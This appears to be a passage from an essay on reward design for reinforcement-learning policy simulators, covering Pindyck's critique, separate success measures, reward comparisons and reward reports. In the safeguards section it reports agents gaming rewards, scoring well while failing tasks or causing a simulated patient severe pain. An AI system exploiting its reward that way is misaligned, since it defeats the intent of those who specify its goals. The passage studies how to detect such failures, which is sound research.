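Rudd-Jones and colleagues write that the reward in a climate simulator "can be an arbitrary choice" and that the modeller chooses the target of any optimisation. In 2017 the economist Robert Pindyck argued that modellers have so much freedom over the damage function, the discount rate and other inputs to integrated assessment models that they can obtain almost any result they want, and that the precise numbers make the result look more scientific than it is. He also doubted that running a model many times with randomly drawn inputs would help, because the modeller doesn't know what range to draw them from.

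John Weyant, another economist, defended the models in the same journal. He argued that they remain informative when researchers use them to compare results under different policies or assumptions, even if no single forecast deserves much trust.

Reinforcement learning gives the modeller even more freedom to choose, including the algorithm, its settings and the rule for ending an episode. Pindyck's criticism therefore applies fully to a claim such as "the best carbon price in 2040 is $140", but much less to a comparison such as the one between the survival and distance rewards in the AYS model, which holds whichever reward is better.

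"Arbitrary" is also too strong if it means that one reward is as good as another. In the climate example, a weight of 0.05 is wrong for anyone who prefers a steady economy to a collapse. Two rewards that pass every agreed comparison may still lead to different policies, and choosing between them is then a value judgement.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

One safeguard, even when software writes the reward, is to measure success separately from the reward. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards that two automated systems had written for 20 robot-hand tasks. Between 13% and 21% of the rewards gave the agent no useful signal, and another 5% to 10% let it earn a high reward while failing the task.

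The separate measure used to check a reward can be wrong too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared automated methods that write a reward, train an agent and revise the reward. On tests with simulated humanoid robots, nine trained policies reached at least 75% on the benchmark's own measure, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then hand-wrote a policy that hopped backwards and scored about as well. In a care task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed hard enough to cause severe pain. Only two raters took part, but the examples are hard to dispute. For a climate simulator, checking a policy therefore means looking at whole paths of income, warming and inequality as well as the share of runs that meet a target.

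Another safeguard is to train agents under several plausible rewards and report how far their policies differ. In the AYS model, this comparison showed that the late slowdown in growth came from the distance reward. The algorithm should vary too, because a reward can suit one algorithm and not another. Three rewards, three algorithms and five random seeds require 45 training runs, plus any retuning for each reward.

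A narrow spread is only weak evidence that a policy is robust. As with Pindyck's objection to random draws, the spread covers only the rewards that someone thought to try. For example, two epidemic rewards that both omit political consequences could agree closely on early restrictions. A policy would also look robust if the test changed only a weight that has almost no effect, such as the equity weight in GCAM-Gym.

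Documentation would at least let outsiders see the choices developers make. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes that developers publish a document about what a system optimises and why. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes a template that covers the system's purpose, the people it affects, the technical details, the evaluation and plans for maintenance. The template ends with a log of changes, because the reward and its effects may change after the system is in use. The paper includes example reports for a film recommender, a game-playing program and a hypothetical traffic system, but does not test whether such reports prevent bad rewards.

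In the driving audit, only one of the ten papers studied in depth fully described its reward, discount factor, stopping rule and length of time step, and Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for the missing details. They suspect that incomplete descriptions go together with flawed rewards, but they haven't tested this. The AYS publications print three different carbon limits, so even a careful reader can struggle to reconstruct an experiment. A reward report for a policy simulator should also list the rewards that the modeller tried and dropped, and the policies each produced, because the final formula doesn't show them.
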